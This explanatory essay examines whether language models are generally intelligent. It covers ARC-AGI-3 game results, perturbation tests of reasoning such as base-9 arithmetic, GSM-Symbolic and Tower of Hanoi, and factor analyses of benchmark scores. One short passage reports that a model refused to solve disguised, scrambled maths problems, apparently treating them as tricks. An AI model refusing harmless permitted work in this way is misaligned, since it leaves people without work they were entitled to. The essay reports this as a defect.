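With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted the foundation's expectation that models would eventually solve the games but need many more actions than people. The foundation observes that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

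The comparison somewhat favors Astra. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can consider hundreds of possibilities before each move without lowering its score. People could also think before moving, but they had no notepad and were supposed to finish within about 20 minutes. They also had little reason to save actions, because the foundation paid them $5 for each game they completed, however many moves they took. A player who wants to finish quickly may press a key ten times to see what it does when two presses would be enough.

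Astra's best run, however, cost about 19 times as much per game as a successful human player. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation also calculates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but this is a poor comparison because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and profit.

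Chollet's formula for intelligence counts experience but not computation, so by his definition a system can use a lot of computation and still be an efficient learner. The number of actions measures how much experience Astra needed within each game, and by that measure it did very well. But the score leaves out Astra's training, which included far more than any person reads or sees in a lifetime. A test can reduce this advantage by using games that need only basic knowledge, but it can't remove it if training also taught the model how to explore a new game. Astra matched people at learning these games after it was trained, but nobody has shown that a system with only as much experience as a person can become that good at learning.

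### ARC Prize's own reading

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. In the spring of 2026 it argued that models were well short of this because their reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depended on knowledge of the subject. Astra's success at games that need almost no special knowledge suggests that the foundation overstated this difference.

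In September it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after a model succeeded. Its reasons are also good. The games have a fixed format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Real problems often have none of these features. A scientist or manager may have to decide which problem is worth solving, and may not find out for years whether the answer was right.

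The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 gives little indication of either.

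## Do small changes to a problem still break the models?

The ARC tests give models problems they have never seen. Perturbation tests instead start with a problem that a model already solves. Researchers change something that should make no difference and see whether the model still solves it. A large drop in performance is a sign of brittleness. It suggests that the model has mostly stored answers or narrow procedures, because a model that had learned a general method should do about equally well on both versions.

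*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the basic design with 677 pairs of school arithmetic problems. Each pair has an original problem and a version with different character names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The steps and the answer stay the same, so a model that solves only the original must have relied on something besides the mathematics.

Other tests keep the method the same but make the task less familiar. Their results are harder to interpret because the unfamiliar version may also be more difficult.

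### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task, including two-digit addition. People normally count in base 10, where each column is worth ten times the one to its right. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right, and the digits stop at 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, you first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. You write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 63 instead of 62. Anyone who understands why carrying works can do this, though perhaps slowly.

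The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4, the best model at the time, when it worked in steps.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
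| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Misunderstood instructions cannot explain most of this. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 easy questions about each altered rule, such as which number comes next in base 9, and it got at least 90% right on all four tasks. Half of the openings in the chess test were legal, so 53.6% is little better than guessing. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used, which suggests that it depended on having seen similar sums.

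But GPT-4 did more than recite. Its score in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, which would be surprising if the two had nothing in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

Later reasoning models seem to handle altered conditions much better, at least in programming. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting what a program would do after a stated change, but scored below 50% when they first had to infer something hidden. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and an input of 3 gave 10. To predict what an input of 5 would have given, a model must first infer that the secret number is 7. Because this takes an extra step of reasoning, the lower score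 shows a weakness but doesn't show that small changes break the models.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Thomas McCoy and his colleagues predicted a kind of brittleness in language models. A network trained to predict text should favour probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tests used a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same steps decode any message, but the models were more accurate when the decoded message was a likely sentence.

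In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in steps. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable ones. It also used more tokens on improbable messages, so they were harder for it even when it got them right.

The models had also done worse at rare versions of common tasks, but this gap had nearly closed. o1-preview scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% at forming them from the first. When McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder, the gap returned. In one, every word in a list began with "i", and the model was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Equal scores near 100% can therefore hide a difference that would show up on harder problems.

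McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running code, because the result does not depend on how likely a sentence is. Current models can often run code, so a weakness in the model alone may not affect someone who uses it with tools.

### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

The best-known test of small changes to math problems is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It uses 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, with 50 versions of each that change the names and numbers. Further versions add steps or include a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows results for five of the 25 models.

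| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | An irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to have larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder,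 and this accounted for about half of those eight cases.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their differences are not significant under a test that other critics prefer, though they don't consider such tests very important. A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions, but they all took the same 100 original problems. If the originals happened to have easy numbers, all the models would tend to do worse on the new versions.

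Problems with extra conditions require more reasoning, so the lower scores on them are not evidence of brittleness either. The o1-preview model did as well on these problems as on the simpler versions.

The strongest part of the study is its test of problems with irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Długosz and colleagues did not examine these problems, so their criticism does not apply to this result.

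A defender of the models can say that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a reader may assume that the examiner wants every number used. This defense is weak for the kiwi problem, because small kiwis still count toward the total. It is more plausible for another problem, which asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the problems to people, so we don't know how many students would make the same mistakes.

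### The Illusion of Thinking

A puzzle can also become longer while its rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, and the same method works for any number of discs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models failed abruptly once such puzzles reached a certain size, and that giving the models the method did not help.

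*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models may have run out of room to answer, which would not show that they can't reason. It estimates about ten tokens per move, so a list of moves for 10 discs takes about 10,000 tokens and one for 15 discs takes about 330,000. If a model wrote out the whole list again at each step, even eight discs would take more than 300,000 tokens.

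Critics also found a mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a three-seat boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original study included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

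Shojaee and colleagues now consider only the cases with five pairs or fewer, and reply that most of the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because the three-pair puzzle can be solved and its solution takes only about 110 tokens. It shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at keeping track of even a few constraints. The failures on very long puzzles show much less about intelligence, since most people would also make a mistake somewhere if they wrote out a thousand moves by hand. A sensible person with a computer would write a program, as GPT-6 Astra did for the maze game in its ARC-AGI-3 test.

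### Tests of newer models

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, and wrote the text back and forth across a grid. When a disguise needed explaining, they described how it worked in the prompt.

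GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two models that anyone can download, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Some of their failures may be due to a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is a real defect but not a failure of mathematical reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it.

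Even the better models had weak points. Gemini scored 99% on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that this benchmark uses ciphers and reversals rather than naturally occurring changes, so a small drop on it does not guarantee a small drop in ordinary use.

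Ordinary typing errors were a problem for older models. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 100 school problems fell from 90% to 70% when some letters were swapped, even though it reasoned step by step. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that reasoning can help a model work out what a garbled problem says before solving it, but mainly when the change does not also disrupt the reasoning.

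Small changes also still cause some failures on hard mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists olympiad problems that leading models answered less accurately after the organisers made changes such as using new names, rephrasing the text or adding irrelevant information. These are selected examples, so they show that the failures still happen but not how often.

Recent models lose the most points when the problem itself contains an error. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on many-step scientific tasks. GPT-5.6 completed 96.4% of the normal tasks correctly, but its score fell by 31 percentage points when a task rested on a false premise. The older GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on the normal tasks but lost less on those with a false premise. When the researchers corrupted the data or statistical evidence, all eight models tested lost between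 34 and 53 points. They still got nearly as far through the tasks as before, which suggests that they usually carried on without dealing with the corrupted evidence.

A false premise should change a model's response, because the model now needs to notice the error. So these results show poor checking more than dependence on familiar wording. The computer-using agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had a similar weakness. In practice, poor checking may matter more than trouble with base 9, because real data often contain errors and people rarely warn the model about them.

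The best models now lose much less accuracy than older ones when someone rewords or disguises a problem. Irrelevant information still sometimes misleads them, and they are still poor at noticing false premises and bad data. It is less clear whether they still favour probable answers, because the evidence comes from o1-preview, which is two years old.

### People have the same problem

People also reason worse when a problem's content is unfamiliar or contradicts what they believe. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. But the argument is invalid, which is obvious if you replace "roses" with "dogs".

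People show a similar effect in the Wason selection task. They see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but most people miss the 7. They do much better when the same logic applies to a familiar rule, such as a legal drinking age.

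*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and language models on three kinds of logical problem, including this one. Both answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference. GPT-4's lower score on premises that contradict common sense fits this pattern.

Newer models may depend less on content. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly judged 99.6% of 256 classic syllogisms when they used ordinary words, and all of them when they used long random symbols. But when it also had to draw a diagram for each syllogism in symbols, about 10% of its correct judgments came with a wrong diagram. A correct judgment does not always mean that the model has the whole argument right.

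Wu and colleagues suggest that people differ from models because people could handle unfamiliar conditions with enough time, even if they make mistakes when rushed. This is plausible for base 9, although they did not test it. But GPT-4 also improved greatly with more examples, and later models that reason at length have done better on several of these tests. If we excuse people's errors because they would do better with more time, we should also judge models by what they do when they have time to reason.

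### What brittleness shows about generality

If small changes to a problem make a model fail, that is good evidence that its skill is narrower than its benchmark score suggests. GPT-4 scored 98% on addition in base 10, but its skill was mostly limited to that base, the one people normally use. A model that fails whenever the conditions change has a collection of procedures for particular tasks and little of what Chollet calls intelligence.

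But most of the results fall between complete success and complete failure. GPT-4 showed a limited kind of generality on the base 9 sums. It got more than a third of them right, far more than guessing would achieve, so it had part of a general method but applied it unreliably. The chess result is closer to no generality at all, but it covers one task and a model from 2023.

A sceptic who says that brittleness rules out general intelligence also has to explain the human results. Kelly and Chollet can accept that people have no general intelligence either, because they already claim that human intelligence is specialised. But then brittleness doesn't distinguish people from machines, and it gives no reason to think that machines will remain narrower than people. Someone who believes that people *are* generally intelligent has to accept that a general intelligence can be somewhat brittle, and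 the dispute is then about how brittle it can be.

### What each side should predict

If models are acquiring general methods, the next generation should lose even less accuracy when a problem changes superficially, including when researchers invent the change after the model's training has ended. Models should also get better at noticing false premises without special training, since that is part of understanding a problem.

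A sceptic should predict that the losses will disappear only on the kinds of change that researchers have already published. The templates behind *GSM-Symbolic* can produce any number of altered problems, and a developer could train a model on them as easily as a researcher could test it. If the sceptic is right, each new kind of change should bring back a loss of about the same size.

The evidence so far supports each side in part. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 13 disguises support the defender, though ciphers and reversed text are common on the internet. GPT-5.6's larger loss on false premises supports the sceptic, because the newer model should have done better if this ability had improved along with the others. A fair test would use a new kind of change and keep it secret until after the model's release. It would also use problems hard enough that the model solves only about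 80% of the unaltered versions, because McCoy's results show that a difference may not show up on easy problems.

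## Is there a general factor in language models' test scores?

If Kelly's many-dimensions claim is right and intelligence is a set of separate abilities, a language model's score in law should be a poor predictor of its score in mathematics. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same tests and comparing their scores, as psychologists have done with people for more than a century.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on all tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, later called *g*, contributed to all the results.

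*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ from person to person. Researchers have found the same pattern within other species, including orangutans, dogs and deer.

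### How factor analysis works

To look for a general factor in language models, researchers treat each model as a test-taker. They first rescale every test so that the average score is 0 and the variance is 1. The simplest version of factor analysis then assumes that

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $g_i$ is the model's general ability, which nobody observes directly. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test reflects that ability. The term $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including luck and skills specific to the test.

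If a single factor explains why test scores correlate, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%. Researchers start with the observed correlations and find the loadings that best reproduce them. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, they add more factors.

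Principal component analysis is a related method that makes no assumption about hidden abilities. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, and calls this the first component. Suppose that $K$ tests all correlate at $r$. The tests then get equal weights. The sum of their scores has a variance of $K + K(K-1)r$, because each test adds 1 and each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs adds $r$. Dividing by $K$ puts the sum on the same scale as a single test, and dividing by $K$ again gives its share of the total variance:

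$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If every pair among five tests correlates at 0.7, the first principal component accounts for 3.8/5, or 76%, of the variance in scores. The other four components account for 6% each. Factor analysis would attribute only 70% to the general factor, because it excludes the variance specific to each test.

These percentages can mislead, because the first component accounts for 20% of the variance in five tests even if they are completely unrelated, and 50% in two unrelated tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an analysis by Ruan and colleagues in which the first component accounted for about 80% of the variance across seven benchmarks and 77 models. The formula implies that seven tests would have to correlate at about 0.77 to give that result.

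### Three factors in 29 early models

The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found more than one factor. It used the results of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The tasks included answering questions about a passage, summarising news articles and solving school arithmetic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

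A standard procedure for balancing accuracy against simplicity suggested three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43.

Some models ranked very differently on different factors. GPT-NeoX had the highest language-modelling score of the 29 models but was below average at reasoning. Instruction training may partly explain such cases, since models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This is what we would expect if the many-dimensions claim were true.

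However, 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored more than three standard deviations above the average, while no other model scored much more than one above it. In the published scores, those two models account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in reasoning, so the factor might look quite different without them.

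The names of the factors are also partly guesswork, because a benchmark's title is a poor guide to what a factor means. A test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions had very high loadings on "reasoning", while two tests of deductive reasoning had fairly low ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a project that rated tasks on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention and reasoning, and found that benchmarks often test abilities they were not designed to test.

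### A strong general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, where many developers publish slightly altered copies of one another's models. Near-copies would have nearly the same scores on every test, so they removed these in several stages and kept 591 models. Less strict selections, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

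Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities below it (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), as in a leading theory of human intelligence. That model could fit the data only if some variances were negative, which is impossible. A simpler model did fit, with one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined.

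A general factor this strong would be unusual in people. It is stronger in models partly because the tests measure them more precisely than they measure people. Many of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, lower but still above the human figure.

The tests were also more alike than the ones psychologists give to people, and none involved pictures or spatial reasoning. Nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice benchmark, so a model that had trouble with its format would have lost marks on all nine. Even so, verbal tests for people, which are also fairly similar, typically correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

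The individual correlations are more surprising than the average. Scores on questions about law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with scores on questions about health, but scores on two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.35. The mathematics sets were short, and the average score on each was between 31% and 33%, when guessing would give 25%. Many models were probably guessing, and guesses on one set can't predict guesses on another. Tests that are too hard for most models can therefore make a shared ability look like two separate ones.

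Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they do not think the scores establish intelligence. In their view, a test of intelligence requires new problems, and a model may do well because its training covered the material. Its scores would then reflect achievement, like those of a well-prepared student. Chollet draws a similar distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement. The correlations between scores could not settle this, because students who prepared more thoroughly in every subject would also do better in every subject.

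### Ten benchmarks and three psychological tests

More recently, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) took scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. They compared the strength of each possible factor with what random data would produce, and only one factor was stronger.

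That factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 for a graduate-level science test to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, so it accounted for 89% of the variance in the science test and 59% in the exam. The loadings imply an average correlation between tests of about 0.75.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models text and picture versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns and must supply the missing one. In a memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens without going back to boxes already known to be empty. In a card-sorting test, the rule for matching cards is secret and changes without warning.

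A model's overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. Because the sample included only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The result still suggests that the general factor extends to tests that developers had less reason to train for.

The picture version of Raven's matrices did not fit the pattern. Its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, solved 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. People in an earlier study averaged 81%. The models also diverged on the memory test. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast both had perfect scores on the easy version in text, but with only pictures, GPT-5 scored 93% and Grok 1%.

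None of the ten benchmarks in the factor analysis is mainly about pictures. If several had been, the analysis might well have produced a separate visual factor. The single factor is therefore good evidence about the kinds of work the benchmarks cover but weak evidence about anything else.

### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, another of Spearman's inventions, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The median was 0.73. For benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of programming, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (Elsewhere on the page Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and reverses the two category figures, but only this order fits its statement that correlations are slightly lower across categories.)

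The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is the most informative result for assessing the many-dimensions claim. If mathematics and programming were separate abilities, a mathematics test should predict scores on other mathematics tests much better than scores on programming tests, but it predicts them only a little better.

Epoch warns that these figures depend on which models took which tests. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models will correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A wide spread of release dates also tends to raise the correlation. One benchmark in the comparison covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so other tests are more likely to rank them differently.

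### How the Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

Epoch uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because older models took older, easier tests and few models took them all. Epoch AI instead assigns each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. In its simplest form, the expected score is

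$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0%, a model exactly at it scores 50%, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula puts the model 20 points above the difficulty of the first and 10 points below that of the second, so the second benchmark is 30 points harder. If a second model takes only the easier benchmark and a third takes only the harder one, and both score 50%, then the third model is 30 points more capable than the second, even though the second and third models never took the same test.

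Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. The original analysis combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only as comparisons between models. A highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

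The index is useful for following progress after models have mastered the older tests, but it is not evidence that there is only one kind of ability. The formula assumes a single capability, an assumption Epoch itself calls over-simplified, and would give every model a number even if the tests had nothing in common. The index's strong correlation with the benchmarks, at a median of 0.90, is expected because Epoch calculates it from them. The lowest correlation, 0.46, is more informative because it shows that at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the rest.

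### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The studies' findings are closer than their headline results make them appear. The variance formula allows a rough comparison. When correlations differ between pairs of tests, putting the average correlation into the formula gives the smallest share of the variance that the first component could explain.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors reported | Minimum share of first component |
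|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three | 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one narrower | 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 0.75 | One | 77% |

So even the data from the study that reported three factors show a strong general pattern. The average correlation between its tests is higher than psychologists usually find in people. With the correlations typical of people, the first component of 27 tests would explain about 49% of the variance.

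Describing such data with one factor or several is partly a choice. For example, suppose six tests fall into two groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between the groups. The first principal component explains 68% of the variance and the second explains 18%, so one researcher could report a dominant general factor, while another could report two abilities, one for each group, that correlate at about 0.63. Both descriptions fit the correlations, and the second still allows for a general factor above the two abilities. Theories of human intelligence often have this structure, with one general factor above a dozen or more broad abilities.

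The choice of tests also affects which factors an analysis finds. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of raw text prediction, which formed their own factor. The other two factor analyses had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor. The mix of models probably affected the results too, because in 2023 only some models had been trained to follow instructions, and this training raised some scores and lowered others.

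### How well one number ranks the models

A correlation of 0.73 is high, but many pairs of models would still rank in opposite orders on two tests. If scores follow a bell curve, this would happen for about 24% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. For people, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 33%.

Two models swap ranks more often when they are close in overall ability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, each did better on a different part of *OSWorld 2.0*. A single score therefore works well for comparing an old model with a new one, but poorly for choosing between two leading models for a particular job. Kelly's claim that nobody can rank minds is too strong for most pairs of language models but roughly right for the closest rivals.

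His own examples were animals of different species, and these studies have no bearing on them. A general factor among dogs lets researchers rank dogs against each other, but not against squirrels. Likewise, a factor calculated from language models ranks only language models. To place people on the same scale, researchers would have to show that the tests correlate with one another in the same way for people and models. The picture puzzles, which are easier for people than for most models, suggest that they may not.

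## What does the general factor measure?

The correlations behind a strong general factor only describe how language models differ from one another. They don't show that each model has a single ability behind all its scores. For example, large, rich countries tend to win more Olympic medals than small, poor ones in both swimming and archery. This can happen even if the two sports don't draw on a common ability, because rich countries can pay for both.

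### Two unrelated skills with one budget

Suppose that translation and programming have nothing in common inside a model, so developers have to pay for each separately. A developer with a large budget buys more of both. Let $b$ be what the budget adds to each score. Let $u$ and $v$ be everything else that affects translation and programming, such as the quality of the developer's data for each. If $u$ and $v$ vary equally and are unrelated to each other and to the budget, then the scores $b+u$ and $b+v$ have a correlation of

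$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

If the variance of $b$ is four times that of $u$, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. That is higher than the average correlation in any of the three factor studies compared above. With ten unrelated skills of this kind, the first principal component would account for 82% of the variance, and a researcher would report a dominant general factor even though no model had a general ability. Among models with equal budgets, $b$ does not vary, so the correlation is zero.

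Real models may not be like this. But the example shows that correlations alone can't settle the matter, and that models with similar budgets provide better evidence.

### Thomson's alternative to Spearman

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people for more than a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that Spearman's pattern can arise without any general ability. In his account, the mind has many small, independent elements. Each test uses a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If every test uses a random half of the elements, any two tests share about half of their elements and correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for people.

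Some other explanations of the general factor do not assume a general ability. Separate abilities may help each other grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses "psychometric *g*" for the statistical pattern and "psychological *g*" for a single capacity that causes it. Thomson's account accepts the pattern but denies that a single capacity causes it, and researchers who study language models can take the same position. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to models, calls the analogy with human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

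Thomson's account and the budget example both produce a general factor, but improving one ability has different effects in each. If tests share elements, as in Thomson's account, improving one element improves performance on every test that uses it. In the budget example, improving translation does not improve programming. The transfer experiments suggest that tasks share some elements that language models learn in pretraining, such as vocabulary and grammar, but that logic puzzles and some other tasks share little else.

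### Is the factor only a measure of size?

Researchers can often look up one part of a developer's budget, the model's size, which is its number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size accounted for 25% of the variance in the general factor. Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflected size, and tested this with 4,395 downloadable models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items as people swap them.

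A standard factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Size explained about 47% of the differences between language models on this factor. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size as an influence on the abilities and assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, going from 98% to 99% takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 67%. In this analysis the dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that it had been an illusion produced by size.

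His own results don't support this explanation, because the curve alone was enough to split the factor.

| Shape of the relation | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Including size improved the fit on two measures that penalise complicated models but made it slightly worse on others.

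A more direct check was to predict each model's scores from its size and see whether the leftover differences still correlated. They would not if size fully explained the original correlations, but the average rank correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also predicted scores on a task he had left out, and size predicted them less accurately than results from the other tasks did. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone and 1.47 with five components calculated from the other tasks. His own model reduced the error to 1.16, but its improvement over the five components was not statistically significant.

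So the general factor reflects much more than model size, though the rest could still reflect the training budget. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Kearns removed only models with missing results, so his sample probably contains many near-copies, a weakness that Ilić and Gignac took care to avoid.

The general factor could still be real even if it correlated perfectly with size. A car's power depends heavily on the size of its engine, but power is still a real property of the car. If bigger networks are better at learning in general, size causes a general ability. If size improves each skill separately, it is like the budget in the example. The factor would correlate with size in either case, so the correlation isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

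### Krakauer's "rise and fall"

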